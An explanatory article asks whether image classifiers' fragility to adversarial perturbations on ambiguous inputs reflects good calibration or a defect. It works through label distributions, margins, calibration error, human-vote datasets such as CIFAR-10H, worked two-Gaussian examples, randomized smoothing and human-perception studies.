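# Is low adversarial robustness on ambiguous inputs a sign of good calibration or a defect?

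## What ambiguity, calibration and adversarial robustness mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. Its test set might contain a sharp photograph of a cat and a small, blurred picture that a little over half of fifty people label "cat" and the rest label "dog". *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) shows a real image like the second, from a standard test set, which most labellers correctly called "cat" although the votes were scattered.

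Suppose someone changes both pictures too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier's answer goes from "cat" to "dog" both times. Researchers call each altered picture an adversarial example, and a model's ability to withstand such changes is its adversarial robustness. The new answer is plainly a mistake on the sharp photograph. The blurred one is harder to judge, because a model that gave it 55% for cat and 45% for dog was about right, and a small change may be enough to reverse such close odds. The new answer could be a by-product of accurate uncertainty, or it could come from the same fault as on the sharp photograph, which is harder to see when the picture is poor. The dispute is over which explanation is correct and how anyone could tell.

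The starting point is the label distribution, the probability of each label given the input. With two classes one number is enough:

η(x) = P(Y = cat | X = x)

Here x is the picture and Y is its label. η(x) is close to 1 for the sharp photograph and perhaps 0.55 for the blurred one. An input is ambiguous when its label distribution gives substantial probability to more than one class, regardless of what any model predicts. No classifier can be right every time on such inputs. The best policy is to pick the most probable label, and a classifier that always does so is called Bayes-optimal. On pictures like the blurred one, it is right 55% of the time.

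### Boundaries, margins and the attacker's budget

A decision boundary belongs to a particular model. It is the set of inputs at which that model switches from one predicted class to another. For a cat-or-dog model that gives probability p(x) to "cat" and goes with the likelier label, the boundary lies where p(x) = 1/2. The margin of an input is the size of the smallest change that carries it across:

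m(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x)

In this formula, ŷ(x) is the predicted label and δ is the change, a list of small amounts added to the picture's pixel values. The attacker can make changes up to size ε, called the perturbation radius, and an input is fragile when its margin is smaller than ε.

The size of a change δ depends on the measure. The L2 distance is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity distance is the size of its largest entry, so a limit on it caps how far each colour value may move but lets the attacker change all of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted the usual limits of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and 4/255 in L-infinity for the larger pictures of ImageNet.

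A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number runs from 0 to 255 in storage and from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every number by up to eight steps. The L2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times what the L2 limit permits, but an attacker under the L2 limit may shift a single colour value by half its range. The same picture can therefore be robust under only one of the two limits.

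Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change:

robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) with ŷ(x + δ) = y for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly both unchanged and under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run attacks and count the pictures the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a package that runs four attacks in sequence. Robust accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model on their leaderboard in spring 2021 labelled 92.23% of untouched pictures correctly and 66.56% under attack at 8/255.

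All of this assumes that the true label y stays the same under every allowed change to the image. Croce and colleagues explain that the usual limits on those changes are small enough that the label should not change. This is a safe assumption for the sharp picture of the cat. The blurred picture has a near-even label distribution even before it is changed, but the test set records one label for it, and the model is counted as wrong if any allowed change moves its answer off that label.

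### Calibration on average and at a single input

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. A model has average calibration if, among all predictions it makes with confidence c, a share c is correct. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that estimates people's risk of a disease. If the classifier is calibrated, 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the disease.

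The common yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (size of group / total) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

Suppose a model labels 100 pictures at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
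|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The model is a little overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Changing its confidence from 0.90 to 0.85 in the first group and from 0.60 to 0.70 in the second reduces the ECE on these pictures to zero.

The second group, however, might hold ten sharp pictures of cats, for which the answer "cat" is certain to be right, and ten blurred pictures, for which the model's answer has only a 40% chance of being right. The expected number of correct answers is ten plus four, the same fourteen as before, so the ECE is still zero. Yet the stated confidence of 0.70 is too low by 0.30 for every sharp picture and too high by 0.30 for every blurred one.

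Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, define the error at a single input as |a(x) − c(x)|, where c(x) is the model's confidence and a(x) is the true probability that its predicted label is correct. They note that errors in opposite directions can cancel in the ECE, so a low ECE does not imply calibration at any specific point. A low ECE also does not imply that the predictions are informative. For example, a model that outputs "cat, 60%" for every picture has an ECE of zero on a test set in which 60% of the pictures are cats.

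Pointwise calibration is the much stronger condition that the model's probabilities p(x) equal the label distribution η(x) at every input. Gruber warns that people easily confuse the two conditions and that the stronger one is substantially harder to achieve. The claim that the blurred cat picture should get 55% is about a single input, so even an ECE of zero would not establish it.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

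A model can also output 55% because it has seen too little data. For example, a model trained almost entirely on furry cats may output a probability near one half for a sharp photograph of a hairless one, although no person looking at the picture would hesitate. This uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that remains however much one learns.

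Gruber separates them with a coin. Let p be its chance of landing heads, and estimate p by the share of heads in n tosses. The expected squared error in predicting the next toss from that estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)

The first term measures ignorance and shrinks with more tosses. For a fair coin it is 0.025 after ten tosses and 0.00025 after a thousand, while the second term stays at 0.25. More training pictures would reduce the doubt about the hairless cat, which is of the first kind, but not the doubt about the blurred cat, which is of the second. An output of 0.55 could come from either kind.

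In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) distinguish true ambiguity from being on a model's decision boundary. They call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has nonzero probability given that input, which depends only on the problem. (Taken literally, this includes a picture with odds of a thousand to one, so "real probability" is the more useful threshold.) The decision boundary depends on the model, so an input on it may be ambiguous, but it may also belong to one class with certainty or be an invalid image that belongs to none.

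They illustrate this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 test images and took the 300 with the highest predictive entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability across classes. Judging by eye, they found only 18 of these (6%) possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were not proper digits, and some were legible digits that the model was still uncertain about. The selection was subjective and MNIST is unusually clean, so the 6% can't be assumed to hold for photographs. But the result does show that high predictive entropy can be a poor sign of ambiguity.

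Ambiguous inputs probably lie near a good model's decision boundary. Where a band of ambiguous inputs separates two classes, Weiss and colleagues expect the boundary of a well-trained classifier to run through the band. If the boundary runs outside it, the model misclassifies the clear inputs between the boundary and the band. But an input near a given model's boundary may be perfectly clear, so attributing an input's fragility to ambiguity requires evidence from outside the model.

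### Human votes as a stand-in for the label distribution

That evidence usually comes from people, because nobody can read η(x) off a picture. Researchers ask many people to label each picture and use the share who chose each label. For photographs the standard source is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built partly to train classifiers on it. It covers the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a thousand for each of ten classes such as airplane, cat, dog and truck. About 2,570 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each sorted 200 pictures as quickly and accurately as they could. They produced 511,400 judgments, with 47 to 63 per picture and an average of 51. The researchers included obvious images at regular intervals as attention checks and dropped the 14 people who scored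 below 75% on them.

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) report in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* that the pairs people confuse most include dogs and cats, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks. It is less clear how many of the pictures are ambiguous. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) find in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* that the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of them, but unanimity among 51 people is hard to reach. If every picture were perfectly clear and each person independently clicked a wrong label 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on about 36% of the pictures. However, random slips would scatter over the ten classes, and Singh and Pakrashi show that the real second choices fall on related pairs such as cat and dog, so some of the disagreement comes from the pictures themselves. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*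 (2022) uses a stricter criterion and identifies 886 images, under 9% of the set, as the ones that divided annotators most.

Even for those, vote shares are an imperfect estimate of η(x), because 51 votes are few. If 28 people say "cat", the share is 55% with a sampling error of roughly 14 points either way, and a larger crowd might well lean towards "dog". *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) separates this sampling uncertainty from the ambiguity itself. More votes would reduce only the sampling uncertainty. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each human label as a measurement with three sources of error. One is the difficulty of the item, which depends on the picture. The other two come from the annotator, and are lasting tendencies and momentary lapses such as those from fatigue.

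People also give a best guess rather than a probability. If nine in ten pictures that look exactly like the blurred one are of cats, η(x) is 0.9, but perfect judges would all answer "cat", and hurried ones might split 60 to 40. Asking people for percentages doesn't easily solve this. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out from the psychological literature that people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates.

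People can be unsure what an image shows even when it has a definite true label. In the blurred image, a real animal sat in front of the camera, but the low resolution removed the information needed to identify it. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* provides similar examples in noisy video frames. Each frame has a known true label, and a test portion also includes people's judgments of how unsure they were. Their uncertainty also depends on how the image is displayed. The CIFAR-10H workers saw images enlarged to 160 pixels square, which made them less ambiguous than the originals.

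If a model assigns the probabilities instead, they can be badly wrong. An earlier project generated digits meant to be ambiguous and used a classifier to supply their label distributions. When Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel these digits, the majority label changed for about 33% of them, compared with about 3% of ordinary MNIST digits. That is a large share, though some of the changes may be due to chance because each image had only about six annotators.

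Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is itself the correct target, so votes should not be treated as a noisy estimate. They think models should train on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes in proportion to those answers. This is persuasive for politeness, one of their test cases, because politeness depends on little beyond what people think. The argument is weaker when they extend it to a photograph that might show a cat or a dog, because the animal was one or the other.

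The choice of reference can reverse a judgement about calibration. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) took sentence pairs, each judged by a hundred people on whether one sentence follows from the other, and imagined an oracle that outputs the exact vote shares. Scored against the majority label, the oracle is always right but its confidence is often well below 1, so its ECE is 0.25, worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14. By the same measure, a model that gave the blurred cat exactly its 55% would look underconfident by 45 points.

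## The case that calibration requires fragility near the boundary

A model with pointwise calibration has p(x) = η(x) at every input. If it always predicts the more likely label, its decision boundary lies where η(x) = 1/2. "Cat" is slightly more probable on one side and "dog" on the other, so a small change to an input near the boundary can change the prediction. Even a model with perfect probabilities therefore has fragile inputs, and those nearest the boundary have close to even odds. Keeping the prediction fixed there requires moving the boundary, which gives every input between the old boundary and the new one the less probable label.

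The argument does not rely on a flaw in the model, so better training or more data would not remove the fragility. It requires pointwise calibration, meaning calibration on each input, because a model that gives every picture the same output can be calibrated on average and have no fragile inputs.

### From odds to distance

Suppose that η changes by at most L per unit of distance, so |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs. To change the model's answer, an attacker has to bring η from its present value to 1/2. That takes a distance of at least

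m(x) ≥ |η(x) − 1/2| / L

This is a lower limit on the margin. Close odds allow a small margin but don't force one. For an estimate of the margin itself, let ∇η(x) be the gradient, the list of rates at which η changes with each pixel value. A small change δ moves η by about ∇η(x)·δ. The shortest δ that reaches 1/2 runs straight along the gradient, which gives

m(x) ≈ |η(x) − 1/2| / ‖∇η(x)‖

for inputs near the boundary. Both the margin and the gradient's length here are L2 distances. Under an L-infinity limit the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture matter equally, the L-infinity margin is about 1/55 of the L2 margin.

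Showing that ambiguous inputs are fragile also requires an upper limit on the margin. One follows from an assumption in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) that near the boundary, the gap |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| is more than some constant c times the distance to the boundary. Here ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) are the densities of the two classes, each weighted by how common the class is. An input in that zone is therefore less than |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)|/c from the boundary, so it must be close to the boundary if the two densities are nearly equal.

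Under the same assumption, they also prove that the boundary of the most robust classifier possible stays within a distance of order ε from the Bayes-optimal boundary if the latter is smooth, and of order √ε if it may have corners. So at small radii, optimising against the attacker moves the fragile zone only slightly.

### Two overlapping classes

For example, suppose the input is a single number x and the two classes are equally likely. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centered at +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The log-odds of the positive class, ln(η/(1 − η)), are then 2x, so the Bayes-optimal boundary is at x = 0 and an input's margin is |x|. The slope of η is 2η(1 − η), which is at most 1/2, so L = 1/2.

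| η(x) | True margin | Lower limit, with L = 1/2 | Estimate from the local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 24.7 |

Both formulas are accurate at 0.55. At 0.99 the slope estimate is useless, because η is almost flat there and steepens on the way to the boundary.

At a radius of 0.5, the fragile inputs are those between −0.5 and 0.5, where η runs from 0.27 to 0.73. They make up 24% of all inputs. An attacker raises the Bayes-optimal classifier's error rate from 15.9% to 30.9%. The extra 15.0 points come from fragile inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly without the attacker. It already mislabels the other fragile inputs, which are about 9% of all inputs.

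No other classifier does better against this attack than the boundary at zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts from the observation that if an attacker can turn an example of each class into the same altered input, any classifier gets at most one of the two right. In this example, the attacker can shift every positive input down by 0.5 and every negative input up by 0.5. The classifier then faces two normal distributions centred on +0.5 and −0.5, and no classifier can have an error below 30.9% on those. The boundary at zero has at most that error against any attack of this size, so 30.9% is the lowest error any classifier can guarantee. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same value by a different proof.

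Frank (2024) shows in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that the Bayes-optimal classifier remains the most robust one as long as the radius is at most half the distance between the two means, which is 1 here. At larger radii, giving every input the same label is more robust.

### The price of holding an answer still

Suppose the input at x = 0.10, where η = 0.55, must keep its label under any change smaller than 0.5. The boundary then has to move to −0.40. Inputs between −0.40 and 0 now get the positive label, although η there is as low as 0.31. The ordinary error rises from 15.9% to 17.7%, and the error under attack from 30.9% to 32.2%. The share of fragile inputs barely changes, from 24.2% to 24.0%, because the fragile band has moved with the boundary. I think the most persuasive part of the case is that protecting one ambiguous input makes others fragile.

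Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a general version, which they call "erase or retain". If η is clearly above 1/2 in one part of a stretch of inputs and clearly below it in another, a classifier must either give the whole stretch one label and be wrong more often than necessary on one part, or use both labels and have a boundary somewhere in the stretch, with fragile inputs around it. They also show that the extra error under attack, measured from the Bayes-optimal error, always lies between half the total error from these two sources and the full total.

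When the classes are equally common, the boundary at zero is both the most accurate and the most robust. Dobriban's group found that the most accurate and most robust boundaries differ when one class is rarer. With the same two normal distributions and radius of 0.5, but only 20% of inputs positive, the Bayes-optimal boundary is at x = 0.69 and the most robust one is at 1.39. The most robust classifier labels inputs between these boundaries negative, even though their probability of being positive, η, is between 0.50 and 0.80.

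| Boundary | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Fragile inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (most accurate) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| 1.39 (most robust) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 9.4% |

Here a model can gain stability, but it then mislabels inputs for which one label is clearly more likely. Its probabilities could still be calibrated if it reported η(x) accurately and answered "positive" only when η(x) was above 0.80. The fragility at η = 1/2 therefore follows from calibration together with the rule of picking the more likely label.

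### Whether the label should stay the same

Robust accuracy keeps the recorded label fixed while the input moves, so a changed answer counts as an error. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the conflict between accuracy and robustness to this convention. The usual training objective penalises the largest difference between the model's probabilities at any allowed input x′ and the label distribution η(x) at the original input x. A model that reports η exactly is therefore penalised wherever η varies.

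In the balanced example, an attacker can move the input at 0.10, where η is 0.55, to −0.40, where η is 0.31. A model that outputs 0.31 at the new point is exactly right, but the objective still penalizes it for not outputting 0.55. The penalty is about 0.12 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that the true label distribution is not an optimally robust model of itself. They propose comparing the model's output at x′ with the label distribution at x′, which gives the exact model an error of zero. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 training examples, a small network came close to the true label distribution when trained this way, but not when trained on the usual objective.

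The proposal is harder to carry out for photographs because nobody knows the label distribution at an altered picture. Pang's group instead minimise an upper bound, which is the usual objective with a different measure of distance, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Their redefinition makes clear what an ideal model would do but gives no direct way to check whether a real model does it.

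*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats the same mismatch as a fault in the training data. In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked copies of its training images, which keep their original labels. If the attack changes the label distribution, some of those labels are wrong. For the move from 0.10 to −0.40, the share of wrong labels is at least 0.55 − 0.31, or 24%.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, begin with a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They model the demand for robustness by spreading each example's label over its neighbourhood, which blurs the classes together, and they prove that this blurring can never lower the Bayes-optimal error. Their limits on achievable robustness need more care, because one of their theorems uses a strict definition under which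 an input can count as robust only if its label is certain. Every input in the two-normal example has some uncertainty, so the unavoidable error is 100% under that definition, compared with 30.9% under the usual one.

If some changes of label are legitimate, a robustness test should allow for them. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, propose that a model should keep its answer constant around an input exactly as far as the Bayes-optimal classifier does. The input with η = 0.55 would then need a margin of 0.10, and the one with η = 0.99 a margin of 2.30. By this standard, fragility on the ambiguous input is not a defect, but changing the answer on the other input after a step of 0.5 would be. They also construct a case in which a single radius for all inputs, only slightly too large, makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree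 on half of all inputs.

Other papers make smaller parts of the argument. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, hold that models should be less confident near the decision boundary, but set out to show that real networks often are not. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) locates the tension in the training loss. When η is near 1/2, convex losses, a common family, favour outputs close to the boundary, which robust classification should penalise. (In that title, a "calibrated" loss is one whose minimisation also minimises the error of interest. The term does not refer to accurate probabilities.) *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that small shifts in estimated probability near 0.5 can reverse decisions without worsening the overall calibration error, and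 concludes that stability and calibration are distinct. Pang's group come closest to the whole argument, but none of these works argues all the way from accurate probabilities to the claim that fragility on ambiguous inputs is a sign of good calibration.

### The same link in randomized smoothing

A well-known defence ties margin to probability by construction. In randomized smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe it, a base classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with fresh normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p under the noise and there are two classes, no change with an L2 length below

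R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero and the guarantee vanishes at even odds.

The proof uses the worst base classifier that still gives the top answer with probability p, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. For this classifier, moving the picture by δ lowers the top answer's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.06 at p = 0.55 and 1.16 at p = 0.99.

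This is another form of the earlier lower limit on the margin. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by that maximum rate gives the guarantee, σΦ⁻¹(p). More noise raises the guarantee for a given p but also hides the picture's content. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy of their smoothed classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

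The p in this formula measures how consistently the base classifier answers under noise, not η(x). In the two-normal example, with a base classifier that answers by the sign of x and σ = 0.5, the input with η = 0.55 has p = 0.58. Its guaranteed radius is 0.10, which equals its true margin, as Cohen et al. prove for every linear classifier. But a network could answer "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies of a blurred picture whose label distribution is nearly even, and the picture's guaranteed radius would then be large. Smoothing therefore connects ambiguity to fragility only if the base classifier's answers vary under noise on inputs whose label distribution is nearly even.

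### Where the inference fails

A calibrated model's answer on an ambiguous input can be stable under attack. Suppose η, the true probability of "cat", is 0.55 for a blurred picture and for every picture the attacker could turn it into, because the blur has removed any detail that would have changed the probability. A calibrated model outputs 0.55 and answers "cat" for all of them, and it is wrong 45% of the time with or without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues note the extreme case, in which η never crosses 1/2 and a classifier that always gives the same answer is as accurate as possible at every attack radius.

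Equally ambiguous inputs can also have different margins. In one of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and η is 1/4 up to zero and 3/4 above it. The inputs at 0.01 and 0.90 have the same label distribution, but the margin at 0.90 is ninety times as large.

The opposite failure occurs where η is steep. If every distance in the two-normal example is shrunk tenfold, the means are at ±0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The Bayes-optimal error is still 15.9%, but the input with η = 0.99 now has a margin of 0.23 instead of 2.30. At a radius of 0.5, nearly every input is fragile, including some with η above 0.9999. In another of Frank's examples, no input is ambiguous. Inputs within 1/4 of zero are always negative, and those from there out to 1 in either direction are always positive. With the densities Frank chose, 16% of inputs are still fragile at a radius of 0.1.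 At radii of 1/8 or more, a classifier that labels everything positive is among the most robust, even though it mislabels the whole negative class, which is a tenth of the data.

So the argument requires η to cross 1/2 within the attacker's radius, and the value of η at the input alone does not determine whether it does. Conversely, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that if the correct prediction is the same at every point the attacker can reach, ordinary and robust training arrive at the same optimal classifier given unlimited data, so accuracy no longer requires fragility. The algebra cannot establish whether photographs of cats and dogs are close enough together for η to cross 1/2 within a radius of 8/255, because that depends on the images.

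Calibration also constrains a model only where inputs occur. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook treatment, compares the prediction on each altered input with that input's own true label. By that definition, a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input, but it can have them if the data leave gaps, because its predictions in the gaps do not affect its accuracy. A photograph with a computed pattern of pixel changes may well fall in such a gap. A model can match the label distribution on every natural picture and still make arbitrary predictions in the gaps, which calibration does not require.

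## The case that the fragility is a defect

Calibration requires a classifier to be fragile only on inputs that an attacker can push past the point where the labels are equally likely. Researchers who consider fragility a defect can accept this and still hold that it explains little of what attacks reveal. Attacks also change ordinary networks' answers on pictures that nobody finds hard. On hard pictures, a faint change to the input can shift the networks' probabilities much more than it should. In one experiment where the researchers could compute the best possible classifier, its boundary was robust, but the networks learned fragile ones.

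### Fragility on clear pictures

RobustBench lists one undefended network for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training. It labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. So for practically every picture the network gets right, the attacker can find a change within that limit that makes the network mislabel it.

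Most of those pictures are not ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each test picture by how far the CIFAR-10H votes depart from its recorded label, and more than 80% score below 0.1. The undefended network mislabels about 5% of the test set. So at least 75% of the test pictures are ones that people largely agree on and that the network labels correctly until someone attacks it. Even if every other picture had to be fragile, robust accuracy could still be about 75%.

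High accuracy doesn't require this much fragility either. The leaderboard's top entry, from 2024, has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its ordinary accuracy is about one point lower than the undefended network's, although it is a larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images.

An attack might conceivably change what a picture shows, and the new answer could then be right. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice such changes. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The alterations moved each colour value by at most 2 to 16 steps out of 255. People's choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The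 effect is real but small, and the task was designed to expose it, since both versions showed the same object and participants could not choose between them by identifying it.

When people had to say whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, again without a time limit, they were still mostly right after a change of up to 32 steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The change raised their error rate to 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the same pattern turned upside down.

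The networks' wrong answers are also often confident. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) took 71 robust models from the leaderboard and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. They attacked both kinds with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixel values in the direction that increases the model's loss and keeps the total change within the budget. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the ordinary models under attack were on average more confident when wrong than when right. They gave few right answers under attack, so their average confidence when right is based on few pictures, but their confidence when wrong was high regardless of that comparison.

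PGD searches for confident mistakes, because its loss is largest when the model gives the true label almost no probability. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) makes the same observation about attacks in general. But PGD can find only mistakes that the model already makes. A model with pointwise calibration outputs 99% for "dog" only on pictures that are 99% likely to show a dog, so an attacker who starts from a clear cat would have to reach such a picture within 8/255 to get that output.

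Smith and Gal also explain how a model's response to an ambiguous input should differ from its response to an unfamiliar one. Their method uses many plausible versions of a network and computes the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If every version of the model gives the blurred picture 55% for "cat", the average prediction and each single prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If half the versions output 99% and the other half 11%, the average is still 55%, but the mutual information is 0.49 because the versions disagree, and more data could resolve the disagreement. Smith and Gal expect ambiguous images to have high entropy and low mutual information, and they state that such images are not adversarial. After a successful attack,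 the entropy is often low. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy, so it is then low too, and neither measure indicates ambiguity or ignorance.

### Small shifts and large jumps

Suppose the attacker does start from the blurred picture, which a model labels "cat" with 55% probability. Robust accuracy counts one failure whether a faint change lowers that probability to just under 50% or to 1%. In the first case, the label flips but the probability hardly moves, and a perfectly calibrated model might do the same. In the second, the model goes from near-even odds to near-certainty that the picture shows a dog.

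We can compare these moves in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Going from 0.55 to 0.50 changes the log-odds by 0.20. To justify that change, the alteration would have to be 1.2 times as likely in a picture of a dog as in a picture of a cat. Going from 0.55 to 0.01 changes the log-odds by 4.80, which would require a ratio of 121. In the example with two normal distributions, the true log-odds are 2x, so the first move corresponds to a distance of 0.10 in x and the second to a distance of 2.40.

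| Change in output | Change in log-odds | Distance that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 to 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 to 0.01 | 4.80 | 2.40 |

If a model's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.01 over a distance of 0.10, its slope is 24 times too steep. So pointwise calibration allows the answer to change but limits how far the probability may fall.

For photographs the true slope is unknown, but people can label the altered picture as well as the original. Let p be the model's probability for "cat" and q the share of people who answer "cat". The test is the ratio

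r = |change in log-odds of p| / |change in log-odds of q|

where both changes come from the same alteration δ. If q were an exact measure of the label distribution, a model with pointwise calibration would have r = 1 for every alteration that moves q. A value far above 1 means that the model overreacts. A value far below 1 is also an error, since the model then ignores something that changes people's minds. If people's answers do not move at all, the ratio is undefined and one has to look at the model's change alone.

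The test needs many votes to detect small shifts. With 51 people per picture and nearly even answers, the sampling error of a difference in log-odds is about 0.40, twice the innocent shift of 0.20. Reducing the error to 0.10 takes about 800 people per picture. But 51 people would be enough to detect the jump of 4.80, which is twelve times the sampling error.

Careless answers also bias the ratio. If 4% of answers are random clicks, a true fall from 0.55 to 0.01 appears in the votes as a fall from 0.55 to 0.03. The measured change in log-odds is then 3.7 instead of 4.8, so r comes out 30% too high, a small error compared with a factor of 24. If people give their best guess, r comes out too low, because the votes can swing from mostly "cat" to mostly "dog" when η has barely crossed one half.

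In the cat-and-dog results of Veerabadran and colleagues, the human error rate rose from 8.9% to 13.5%, a change of 0.47 in log-odds. A network that went from 99% for the right label to 99% for the wrong one would move by 9.2, about twenty times as far. This comparison gives only the order of magnitude, because the human rates pool many pictures and the network's figures are hypothetical.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, come closer to running the test, although they compared error rates instead of log-odds. They altered photographs of animals to mislead ResNet-50 networks, then showed the altered photographs for a fifth of a second to online workers, who chose among nine categories. Other ResNet-50 networks, trained from a different random start, labelled the same photographs. Changes computed from an ordinary network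 strongly affected these other networks but had almost no effect on people.

Changes computed from an adversarially trained network had a much stronger effect on people. At an L2 length of 30, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. People needed roughly twice as large a change as the adversarially trained networks did for the same disruption, so by the human standard those networks are too sensitive, and the ordinary network is badly wrong.

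The same experiment limits what a critic can call a defect. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in such a picture, shifts each number by about 20 steps out of 255, five times the usual ImageNet limit. A change that large can move even a clear photograph into another category for people too, so a model that never changed its answer would be wrong.

### Comparing sensitivity with the model's own uncertainty

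Collecting votes on altered inputs is expensive, so it would be convenient to judge a model's sensitivity by its own stated uncertainty. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose the score

SUA(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

S(x) is the average divergence between the model's prediction at x and its predictions at altered versions of x, such as paraphrases. H(x) is the entropy of the prediction at x, and λ is a weight with a default of 1. A positive score means that the model's output changes more than its uncertainty accounts for. The premise is that a model should make less confident predictions when its answers are unstable.

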